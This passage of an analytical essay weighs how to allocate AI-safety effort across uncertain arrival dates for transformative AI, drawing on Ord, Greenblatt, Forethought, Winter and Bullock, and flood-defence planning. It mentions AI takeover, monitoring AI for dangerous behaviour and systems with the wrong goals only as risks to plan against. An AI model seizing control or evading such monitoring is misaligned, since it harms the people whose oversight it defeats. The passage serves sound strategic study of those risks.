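Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and three times the leverage of late arrival. The weights are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival. Early arrival has 43% of the total weight, more than twice its probability, though late arrival still has more.

If p is the probability of early arrival, early arrival carries more weight when its leverage is more than (1 − p)/p times that of late arrival. At 20%, it needs more than four times the leverage, and at 50% any advantage in leverage is enough. People who disagree about where to spend the next pound may therefore disagree about the forecast, the leverage or both.

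Turning the weights into a budget also requires an assumption about how much good each extra pound does. If every pound did as much good as the one before, the foundation should spend everything on the date with the most weight, but later pounds usually do less. If the benefit of an extra pound is the weight divided by the amount already spent, the best budget is proportional to the weights, in this case 43% for early arrival and 57% for late. If returns diminish more slowly, so that the total benefit grows with the square root of spending, the best budget is proportional to the squares of the weights, and the early share falls to 36%.

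### Ord's case for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord gives two reasons for a wide distribution over arrival dates. One is that well-informed people from different fields disagree. Anyone who considers only a narrow range of years has to think that equally well-placed peers who disagree are almost certainly wrong, even though such peers see things more clearly than they do about half the time. The other is that the forecasters' own distributions are wide. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord says averaging the three would be a reasonable choice.

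A broad distribution over arrival dates can still give early arrival a substantial probability. If you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives early arrival a 60% chance and the other 10%, your own estimate should be 35%, which is still far too high to ignore.

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least prepared. In the example above, the foundation hedges by spending 43% of its budget on early arrival, which has a 20% probability. If it spent its whole budget there, it would be betting on early arrival. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly and may have started to bet on early arrival. He says he can't be sure, because nobody can easily see the whole field's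 work.

One commenter on Forethought's essay thinks the field hedges badly. They say researchers work on many problems besides alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) without asking how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. They also think too few people are trying to delay AI, even though delay looks more attractive when there is less time to solve alignment. If the commenter is right, even people who are very worried about early arrival can spend their time on work that would come too late.

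Planning for late arrival is also difficult because the world will have changed. Ord suggests that by 2035, American export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry, China may have invaded Taiwan, and mass unemployment may have made voters much keener on regulating AI. He therefore wants planners to be more open to ideas that could not work today, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is currently in charge.

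### What a slow project loses

Ord used to think there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but he now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have much impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to notice it. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. If the book would be worthless in that case and unaffected otherwise, the chance of early arrival lowers its expected value by about 20%.

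If there is a probability q that AI arrives before a project pays off, the project keeps 1 − q of its expected value. It beats a project that pays off immediately if it would do more than 1/(1 − q) times as much good if AI doesn't arrive first. That ratio is 1.25 when q is 20%, 2 when q is 50% and 5 when q is 80%. Ord notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a slow project can often be the better choice when q is 20% or 50%.

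The book would lose more of its value under other forecasts, including more than half under Kokotajlo's distribution from March 2026, which had a median of 2030. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord accepted that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but said this is easily outweighed if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

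Some projects grow that much. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. About ten years ago he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called "AI governance", a phrase Ord did not understand at the time. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. But these are successes, and a planner has to average over the organisations and fields that failed as well.

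The calculation for the book also assumes that the benefit comes all at once. An organisation that does most of its good in its second decade loses more. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, so a benefit due in twelve years has only an even chance of arriving before it.

Ord points out another reason to prefer quick projects. Few people work on AI safety and governance now, and more probably will later, so direct work is more valuable today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

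People may also reject slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete. Ord thinks this is a mistake, since a decision can be right in expectation and still turn out badly. Planners who use minimax regret can also end up rejecting slow projects, because that rule leaves out how probable the disappointing future is.

### A master's degree, with and without leverage

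The 2026 post *Timelines to what? A proposal*, on the blog Multiplier, assigns numbers to leverage. Its author, known as tlevin on the Effective Altruism Forum, first replaces the date of AI's arrival with the dates of the most important decisions. People will make some of these decisions before AI becomes dangerous and others afterwards, when they decide how to use it, so "we'll have transformative AI by then" does not prove that a plan comes too late.

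The distribution of decision importance comes from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He puts 15% of the importance before 2029 and 40% after 2036. This is noticeably later than his forecast for AI itself, in which he gives about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by early 2031.

The post then multiplies each period by an estimate of leverage. Early work gets a high multiplier because fewer people are doing it and we probably know which companies, techniques and political leaders will matter. The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total gives the final shares.

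| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Final share | Share with multipliers of 2, 1, 1 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% | 32% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% | 26% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% | 21% |

If the multipliers were equal, the shares would be 15, 25, 20 and 40%. The multipliers used here nearly triple the earliest period's share and cut the latest period's share by two thirds. The milder multipliers in the last column still give the earliest period the largest share, but only narrowly.

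The author says the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong". They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the author sees comparably good arguments for higher and lower ratios.

The post applies these shares to someone who could take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into a policy job. The degree would make this person 40% more effective in each year up to 2036 and make no difference after that. If they plan around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the two options are equally good, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effectiveness is worth the same as seven years without the degree.

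The two options are otherwise tied, so the choice depends on the distribution. By studying, the person gives up all the weight before 2029 and gains 40% of the weight from 2029 to 2036. With equal multipliers, they lose 15 and gain 0.4 × 45 = 18, so the degree is the better choice. With the post's multipliers, they lose 44 and gain about 17, so the job is better.

The advice changes if the leverage of early work falls below 18/15, or 1.2, times that of work from 2029 to 2036. The post uses a multiplier of 3, so its advice would hold even if the correct figure were half that. A foundation that used the final shares to set its budget would need far more accurate multipliers, because the share it spends before 2029 could reasonably be anywhere from 15% to 44%.

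A degree is also one of the more flexible ways to prepare for late arrival, as the author notes, since it remains useful in many different futures. Research aimed at late arrival is riskier because the researcher has to guess what the situation will look like. It also has less leverage because more people will be working on the problem by then.

### How much the future would be worth

Effort to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is worth more if the future it saves would be a good one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January, adds this consideration. It compares three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It leaves aside how likely each one is and distinguishes two kinds of work:

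- Work against takeover has a value equal to the reduction in the probability of takeover, multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover.
- Work on the quality of the future has a value equal to the improvement it makes to a future without takeover, multiplied by the probability that there is no takeover.

Two Forethought researchers, Mia and Will, estimated the value of a future without takeover. They assumed that almost all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. Reaching such a future requires avoiding several failures, so they estimated the probability of avoiding each one, given that the world had avoided the earlier ones, and multiplied these probabilities.

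| Condition | 2027 (Mia / Will) | 2035 (Mia / Will) | 2045 (Mia / Will) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all the world's resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
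| People reflect well on their values and can compromise with one another | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, where 1 is the best | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Dividing the value for 2035 by the value for 2027 gives 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 for Mia and 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 for Will. These ratios are the basis for the note's claim that the future is worth about 30 to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

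In the first row, where automation comes by 2027, Mia gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead and, if it does, a small group about a 22% chance of seizing power. For China, Mia's estimates are 10% and about 50%. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of no such seizure. By 2035 an American coup looks less likely, because AI would probably develop more slowly and institutions would have time to prepare. By 2045 China is much more likely to lead, which largely cancels this reduction in risk.

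According to the note, the future is worth less on short timelines mainly because of extreme concentration of power, but the estimates don't fully support this. The rows on values and reflection differ more between 2027 and 2035 than the row on power does. This may be partly because Mia and Will also take into account less extreme concentration, such as rule by a hundred people, when they estimate whether good values will prevail. Mia's rounded figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16 instead of 0.14, so the drop after 2035 may be slightly smaller than in the note.

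Mia's and Will's estimates of how good the 2027 future would be differ almost fivefold, but only the ratio between dates matters here, and their ratios are fairly close. This agreement is weak evidence, since they discussed the question with each other. Mia calls several of the numbers "illegible guesses". They also say that the same exercise on a different day could easily have put the short-timeline future first. They consider the principle of counting the future's value more important than the estimates.

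How much risk people can remove also depends on when advanced AI arrives. On short timelines, few others are working on the problem and the danger is greater, so each researcher may achieve more. Longer timelines give money, staff and knowledge time to grow. The effective altruism community, which pays for much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by 2 to 6. Funders would also have time to build organisations that can spend large sums, and might be able to use AI systems to do safety research.

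Forethought concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if advanced AI arrives in 2 to 10 years. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now should focus on the early end of that range, and funders on the late end. Work on the quality of the future probably has the most leverage if AI takes 10 years or more, mainly because people are then more likely to avoid a takeover, and this work only matters if they do. Forethought is unsure whether improving the future would itself be easier later. People will understand the problems better, but the AI safety community may have lost its influence over the leading companies, especially if governments or China take the lead.

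These results are compatible with the *Multiplier* post's preference for early work, but they make its multiplier harder to reach. If a future saved in 2035 is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as one saved in 2027, early work must remove about 4 to 4.5 times as much risk as late work to have three times the leverage.

The last step is still to weight each scenario by its probability. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by two points in the 2027 scenario and one point in the 2035 scenario. On Mia's figures, the leverage is 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 for 2027 and 1 × 0.27 = 0.27 for 2035. If the researcher thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, it gets more weight (2 × 0.27 = 0.54, against 0.42), even though effort would achieve less there.

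### Whether most people should work on early arrival

In his reply to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greenblatt agrees that the distribution should be wide but argues that most people should still focus on short timelines. He thinks early arrival offers more leverage because fewer people are working on it, plans are easier to target when less has changed, and there is more risk to reduce. He also expects people to think more clearly about concrete, near-term problems. He gives early arrival a high probability, with about a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. Taking other experts' views into account makes his distribution a little wider and later, but he says this makes little difference.

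His other argument is that work planned for early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work planned for late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. For example, a team that learns to monitor today's AI systems for dangerous behaviour can apply some of its experience to later ones. By contrast, a ten-year training programme would still be in its early stages if AI arrived in two years.

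We can add this to the earlier rule. Let r be the leverage of early arrival relative to late arrival. Suppose work aimed at early arrival does a fraction t as much good as late-focused work would if AI comes late, and late-focused work does a fraction s as much good as early-focused work would if AI comes early. With p again the probability of early arrival, early-focused work is better if

r > [(1 − p)/p] × [(1 − t)/(1 − s)].

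If p is 20% and nothing carries over either way, early work needs more than four times the leverage of late work to be the better choice. If t is 60% and s is 10%, it needs only about 1.8 times. With the same t and s but Greenblatt's 50% for p, early work would be the better choice with less than half the leverage of late work. How well the work carries over can therefore matter as much as the forecast. The values of t and s here are invented, and Greenblatt gives no figures for them.

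Greenblatt also expects early-focused work to do little damage if AI comes late. One reader doubted this, saying that Anthropic and other companies have argued that careful developers should lead the field because dangerous AI could come soon, and have then advanced AI capabilities themselves. Another commenter answered that these companies exist to build advanced AI and would do so whatever reasons they gave. That may be true of the companies, but people still decide whether to work for them or fund them.

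Harm of this kind lowers t and can make it negative. If early-focused work does a quarter as much harm in a late-arrival future as late-focused work would do good there, t is −25%, and at p = 20% early work needs about 5.6 times the leverage. The value of t will vary by project. Better tests of existing models are unlikely to make a late-arrival future much worse, but a company that trains a more powerful model to study its dangers, or a government that rushes through a bad law, could do lasting damage. Greenblatt says that people who focus on short timelines should think about the downsides on longer ones.

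Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the effort should go into improving the future, rather than just preventing takeover, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. He currently accepts neither claim but says he is very uncertain. Forethought's note tentatively supports the claim about leverage. People who agree with Greenblatt about when AI will arrive could still divide their effort differently because they care about different problems.

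In the July interview, Ord accepted that work on short timelines has special advantages, but he objected to telling everyone to choose projects that pay off within a year or two. He would rather have individuals specialise while governments and the safety community make sure that somebody is covering each plausible period. In his volcano example, if experts disagree about whether the eruption will come within a year or after ten, the town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, though the same person need not do both.

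How much one person can achieve by preparing for early or late arrival depends on what everyone else is doing. If a thousand researchers read the same calculation and all switch to preparing for early arrival, the next one to join them will achieve less, and the neglected work on late arrival becomes more attractive. Someone unusually well placed to found an institution or rise in government may have good reason to spend ten years on it, even if they expect advanced AI soon, provided enough other people are preparing for it to arrive next year.

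## Measures that keep their value when the forecast is wrong

A law that protects employees who report dangerous practices at AI companies is useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2028, in 2045 or never, because a company can build a harmful product at any time. A crash programme to build superintelligence before China does would cost far more and make sense only if superintelligence is close. Hiring AI experts into a regulator falls between the two. The experts may have little to do for years, but if a danger appears, the government can respond much sooner.

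| Kind of measure | Example | What has to be true for it to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in every future | Protection for whistleblowers | Its everyday benefits exceed its cost |
| Buys the ability to act later | Expert staff, testing laboratories, draft laws | A danger is possible, and people would notice it and act in time |
| Pays only if one forecast holds | A crash programme to build superintelligence first | Superintelligence is feasible and close |

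Many measures fit more than one row. A government team that learns to test AI models for dangerous abilities will also find ordinary faults, which may justify part of its cost even if the danger never comes.

### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that keeping a choice open can have a value of its own. Its example was wild land that an owner could develop but never restore. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version, which has two periods. The owner can develop the land now, later or never. At the start of the second period, they learn what the land is worth wild and what it is worth developed.

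Suppose a valley will be worth 60 in the second period if the owner develops it. If the owner leaves it wild, it will be worth 100 if its plants turn out to yield a medicine and 0 if they don't, with equal chances. The wild valley is worth 50 on average, so an owner who plans with averages will develop it. But an owner who waits can keep the valley wild if the plants are valuable and develop it if they are not. This gives either 100 or 60, an average of 80. The option value is the gain from being able to choose after learning the answer:

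option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

W and D are the second-period values of the wild and the developed valley, and E is the probability-weighted average. The option value is 80 − 60 = 20, so the owner should develop at once only if that would earn more than 20 extra in the first period.

Fisher shows that this value is never negative and does not depend on the owner disliking risk. But it exists only if the owner will learn something by waiting and can still act on it, so the option is worth nothing if nobody ever studies the plants.

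Option value is usually used to argue against irreversible projects, but it can also count against a policy because, as the OECD points out, a policy's costs may be irreversible too. An AI company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back. A legislature that passes a detailed AI law can in principle repeal it, but by then companies may have spent years and a lot of money complying.

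### What capacity is worth

Suppose a government thinks an AI danger will appear with probability p. It can spend 20 now to prevent the harm completely. It can wait unprepared and lose 100 if the danger appears, an expected cost of 100p. Or it can spend 3 now on the capacity to act and another 20 only if the danger appears, an expected cost of 3 + 20p.

Building capacity is cheaper than waiting if 3 + 20p < 100p, or p > 3.75%, and cheaper than acting now if 3 + 20p < 20, or p < 85%. An official who puts the probability at 5% and one who puts it at 60% would disagree about whether to act now or wait, but both should prefer building capacity.

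| Probability of danger | Act now | Wait unprepared | Build capacity | Build capacity, but miss half of real dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 7 | 15 |
| 50% | 20 | 50 | 13 | 33 |
| 90% | 20 | 90 | 21 | 57 |

Capacity helps most at a probability of 20%, where acting now and waiting have the same expected cost. Free capacity would cut that cost from 20 to 4, so it is worth 16, and the government can buy it for 3.

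The last column drops the assumption that the government always responds in time. It might not notice the danger, its experts might still be in training, or ministers might hesitate. If it misses half of all real dangers, it pays 20 for each one it catches and loses 100 for each one it misses, so the expected cost is 3 + 60p. Capacity is then the cheapest plan only when p is between 7.5% and about 28%. The official at 5% should wait and the one at 60% should act now, so the plan no longer settles their disagreement.

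### Decisions that are easy to correct

With a new technology, people may not know what to look for. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, which designers could have changed easily in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the effects of lead in petrol.

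Collingridge thought that better predictions would not solve the dilemma, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it. According to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he advised planners to choose options with low fixed costs when nobody knows how much it would cost to fix a mistake. He also advised them to be wary of projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending or specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found these features in nuclear power, the space shuttle and high-rise housing.

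He also warned that a forecast can be self-fulfilling. Energy planners who expect demand to grow may build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, and the planners conclude they were right. Something similar could happen in AI if governments expect a race, prepare to win it, and so convince their rivals that they are in one.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive, and Croy thinks this undermines his case for it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out what monitoring it would cost or how much flexibility was worth paying for. The mistakes might have turned out to be trivial. Counting the options that remain open isn't enough either, because every decision closes some and opens others, and people need to know which ones they will want. Croy concludes that judging what flexibility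 is worth requires some ability to predict, and recommends including some easily corrected options among those under development instead of insisting that every option be easy to correct.

Croy is right that a planner cannot avoid prediction altogether, but the prediction can be rough. In the example, the government has to judge that the probability is between 3.75% and 85% and that it will probably notice the danger, which is much easier than predicting the year.

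### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a similar strategy for AI law. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to put enormous effort into becoming able to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
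2. It is profoundly uncertain what such AI will be able to do, what good and harm it will cause, and how best to manage it.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for this, so they cannot wait until transformative AI exists.

Winter and Bullock's first group of measures would give governments more information. Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details privately to a government agency. Winter and Bullock think this would be a light burden. By their account, a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Independent auditors would later check whether companies had adequate policies and followed them.

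Whistleblowers would need stronger protection, because releasing a dangerous model may be legal. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning. California's AI transparency law protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. A bill in Congress would protect people who report substantial dangers to the government even if the company has done nothing illegal.

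Governments also need people who can test models. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Progress recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

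One proposed measure is to let regulators update the definitions in AI laws. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have needed to pass another bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster.

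Finally, governments should help companies protect their model weights from theft. A company that discovers a dangerous ability before release can delay the release, but this achieves little if a foreign state already has the weights. Winter and Bullock want the American government to write detailed security standards and require them in some federal contracts.

Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to a 2025 proposal to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Congress passes few laws and would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or replace the state laws soon. Winter and Bullock would rather have Congress override particular state laws once it has decided what should replace them.

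### Why not leave it to the market, or restrict AI now

Even someone who dislikes regulation has a reason to want competent AI regulators. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with people who want to leave AI to the market. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing pollution from other fuels. But almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to armies, governments will regulate it, and an unprepared government could do so harshly and badly.

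They also oppose imposing strict limits now, such as a ban on AI research or a licence that companies could get only by proving their systems safe. Governments are bad at predicting technology, and their rules are hard to change. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger if research continued in authoritarian states. Advanced AI might also prevent a war or a pandemic.

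These arguments show that early restriction could fail, but they do not show that waiting will work. Winter and Bullock admit that they rely on a rough rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. Someone who thinks AI is an exception will give that rule less weight. Winter and Bullock answer that this person should support their measures anyway, because an international ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That is reasonable as long as the modest measures do not use up the political will for stronger ones.

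### What the strategy still assumes

Winter and Bullock do make a claim about probability. Their first assumption is that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, and they leave others to defend it. Bullock (2026), in a shorter article, says the argument is overwhelmingly strong if there is "even a small chance" that the predictions of very advanced AI come true. The size of the chance still matters, because in the example capacity is the cheapest plan at 5%, but at 1% the government should save its money.

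They avoid this conclusion by treating money as almost irrelevant. They argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount because even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. But for the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, success has to be worth 20,000 times the cost, and "some positive effect" is much too weak to establish that. By the break-even rule, a 5% chance of success would justify CAISI's $84 million if success saved more than $1.7 billion, which is plausible for preventing a major cyberattack. Spending another billion dollars might achieve much less.

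The new capacity could also lead governments to regulate when they should not. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving regulators a hammer and having them hallucinate nails. Suppose the government sometimes acts, at a cost of 20, when there is no danger. If the probability of danger is 10%, building capacity has a lower expected cost than waiting only if the government acts in less than about 28% of the cases where there is no danger. If it always acts once it has the capacity, the plan costs 23 whatever happens, more than acting at the start.

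A government could also use its powers to punish opponents, which would be worse than needless regulation. Winter and Bullock give the example of the American government's dispute with Anthropic. They think officials abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. In August 2026 a federal court found one of the government's measures against Anthropic unconstitutional, and in September an appeals court upheld another, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government might need the same kind of power in a real emergency.

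Winter and Bullock therefore leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals and favour measures, such as safety testing, that help governments protect citizens without making it equally easy to threaten them. They also suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. But they rely partly on the White House to supervise the agencies, which is little protection if the White House is misusing those agencies. A reader of Bullock's article thinks it will also be harder to build an expert and politically independent regulator because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission.

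Someone also has to decide when to use the new capacity, and Bullock concedes that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to justify it. A government should decide in advance what would make it act, because if it argues until it is too late, it will have paid for the capacity and still suffer the harm.

### Agreement between people with opposite forecasts

Frelinger and Mueller also want to keep options open, but their Rideout strategy is mainly about conflict between states. They think the race to artificial general intelligence is dangerous because countries expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against enemies' AI-enabled weapons, drawing on how the Cold War rivals stabilised their nuclear competition. If rivals cannot expect a quick victory, they have less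 reason to attack. Resilience should be useful under many forecasts, but defences against a particular weapon help only if an enemy builds something like it.

Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), argues for resilience on economic grounds. Jackson thinks countries are competing to get the most from AI over the long run, after subtracting the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that copes well with accidents can therefore do better than a rival with more advanced systems. This would be true even if AI never became superhuman.

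Better evidence that some measures suit many futures comes from agreement between people who expect very different ones. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) brought together writers of the two best-known opposing accounts. Those who wrote *AI 2027* thought that AI able to do virtually everything top humans can do would more likely than not arrive within ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. At the two-day workshop that led to the article, participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

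They describe many policies as sensible "in any possible future world". The table lists the main ones and some reasons each side might want them.

| Measure | If AI soon surpasses people | If AI remains a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment, and on controls that work without it | People have a better chance of keeping control | AI products become more reliable |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | A system with the wrong goals can do less damage | Unreliable systems cause fewer accidents |
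| Transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection | Outsiders can see how quickly AI is improving | Outsiders can find unsafe products |
| Technical expertise in government | Officials can respond sooner | Officials write better ordinary rules |
| Wider use of AI in the economy | Defenders learn to use AI against new attacks | Productivity rises |
| Watching for secret, rapid AI progress | Governments may get some warning | Information about AI still reaches the public |

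The list overlaps heavily with Winter and Bullock's. One of the forecasts published alongside it has turned out to be wrong. All the article's authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but within about a year an AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. None of the measures depended on that forecast, and the case for government expertise is probably stronger now.

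The agreement has limits. Kapoor and colleagues report that *AI 2027* treats alignment as extremely important for very advanced AI, because it predicts that other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman. Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in those other controls. So both sides can support the same research while disagreeing about whether it is a useful extra or the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

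The *AI 2027* side also wants to go much further. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. People who expect AI to remain a normal technology would have little reason to accept the drawbacks of these measures. Measures that everyone supports may therefore be too weak for the future that some people fear most.

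### Whether robust plans exist

This was also the issue in a 2025 dispute about *AI 2027*. In June of that year, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined how the forecasters had estimated when AI would surpass human programmers. Their model tracked the length of the tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In one version, which got about 40% of the probability, this length first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

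4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years, whether AI can initially do tasks that take 15 minutes or only a nanosecond. titotal found little evidence for choosing this curve, and drew six different ones that arguably fit the data if one accepts plausible reasons for ignoring some of the points. On these curves, superhuman programmers arrive anywhere from less than a year from now to never.

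Eli Lifland replied with Kokotajlo's agreement, accepting several corrections and paying titotal $500 for them. He maintained that superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility and challenged others to build a better model. Todd later found *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he examined, but a forecast can be accurate even if its model is poorly supported.

titotal's practical advice does not depend on who was right about the curve. People should look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and avoid actions that would backfire badly if their forecast turned out to be wrong. titotal was particularly worried that people were making major life decisions because of *AI 2027*.

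In a reply, someone working in AI governance accepted much of the technical criticism but doubted this advice. They argued that extreme uncertainty includes a real chance that advanced AI comes soon, so people who do nothing are also taking a risk. They also argued that most of the life decisions in question, such as moving into AI safety or saving more money, would do no lasting damage if AI came late. That seems right for savings, but some people who postpone having children may not get another chance.

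The reply also expressed doubt that good robust plans exist in AI governance. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years might go straight into state politics or work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A person who does some of each may do both badly. Politicians may also accept very different policies in the next few years than in a few decades, so a policy designed for both periods may suit neither.

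This argument is more convincing for individuals than for governments, which can hire testers, protect whistleblowers and pay for long-term research at the same time. The joint list is evidence that some measures are worthwhile under very different forecasts, but not that they would be adequate if AI came soon.

In the capacity example, that worry depends on m, the fraction of real dangers the government misses. Building capacity has an expected cost of 3 + p(20 + 80m). Its advantage over acting now and waiting is greatest at p = 20%, where each of those plans costs 20 and building capacity costs 7 + 16m. That is below 20 only if m is less than about 81%. If the government would miss more dangers than that, building capacity is never the cheapest plan, and the government has to choose between acting now and waiting. To do that, it needs to know whether p is above or below 20%.

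Whether a government can wait for warning signs probably depends on the danger. If AI models gradually become better at hacking, government testers have a fair chance of noticing in time to help hospitals and banks prepare. But a government cannot recover model weights after a foreign state has copied them, so an expert team that starts work after the theft is too late. The government has to decide now whether the risk of theft justifies the cost of better security.

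## Plans that change when a warning sign appears

A government with expert staff and draft laws still has to decide when to use them. If it waits until forecasters agree on a date, it may never act. It can avoid this problem by setting a trigger, an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a planned action. The people of a town below a dam can agree to leave when the water reaches a painted line, even if some of them expect a flood next spring and others expect none in their lifetimes.

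### The Thames Estuary plan

One of the best-known plans of this kind protects London from the sea. When a North Sea storm surge coincides with a high tide, water can flood the low land along the Thames. Walls, embankments and the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river in east London, keep the water out. They protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade.

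The planners did not know how fast the sea would rise, and flood defences are expensive, long-lived and hard to undo. They drew up four packages of measures that the agency could adapt to the rise it observed, according to changingclimate.ca's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*. They also set decision points well ahead of the harm, using a method described in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008). For each indicator, such as sea level, the planners identify when a new defence will be needed and estimate how long it will take to build. They then schedule the decision at least that long before the defence is needed, with an allowance for uncertainty.

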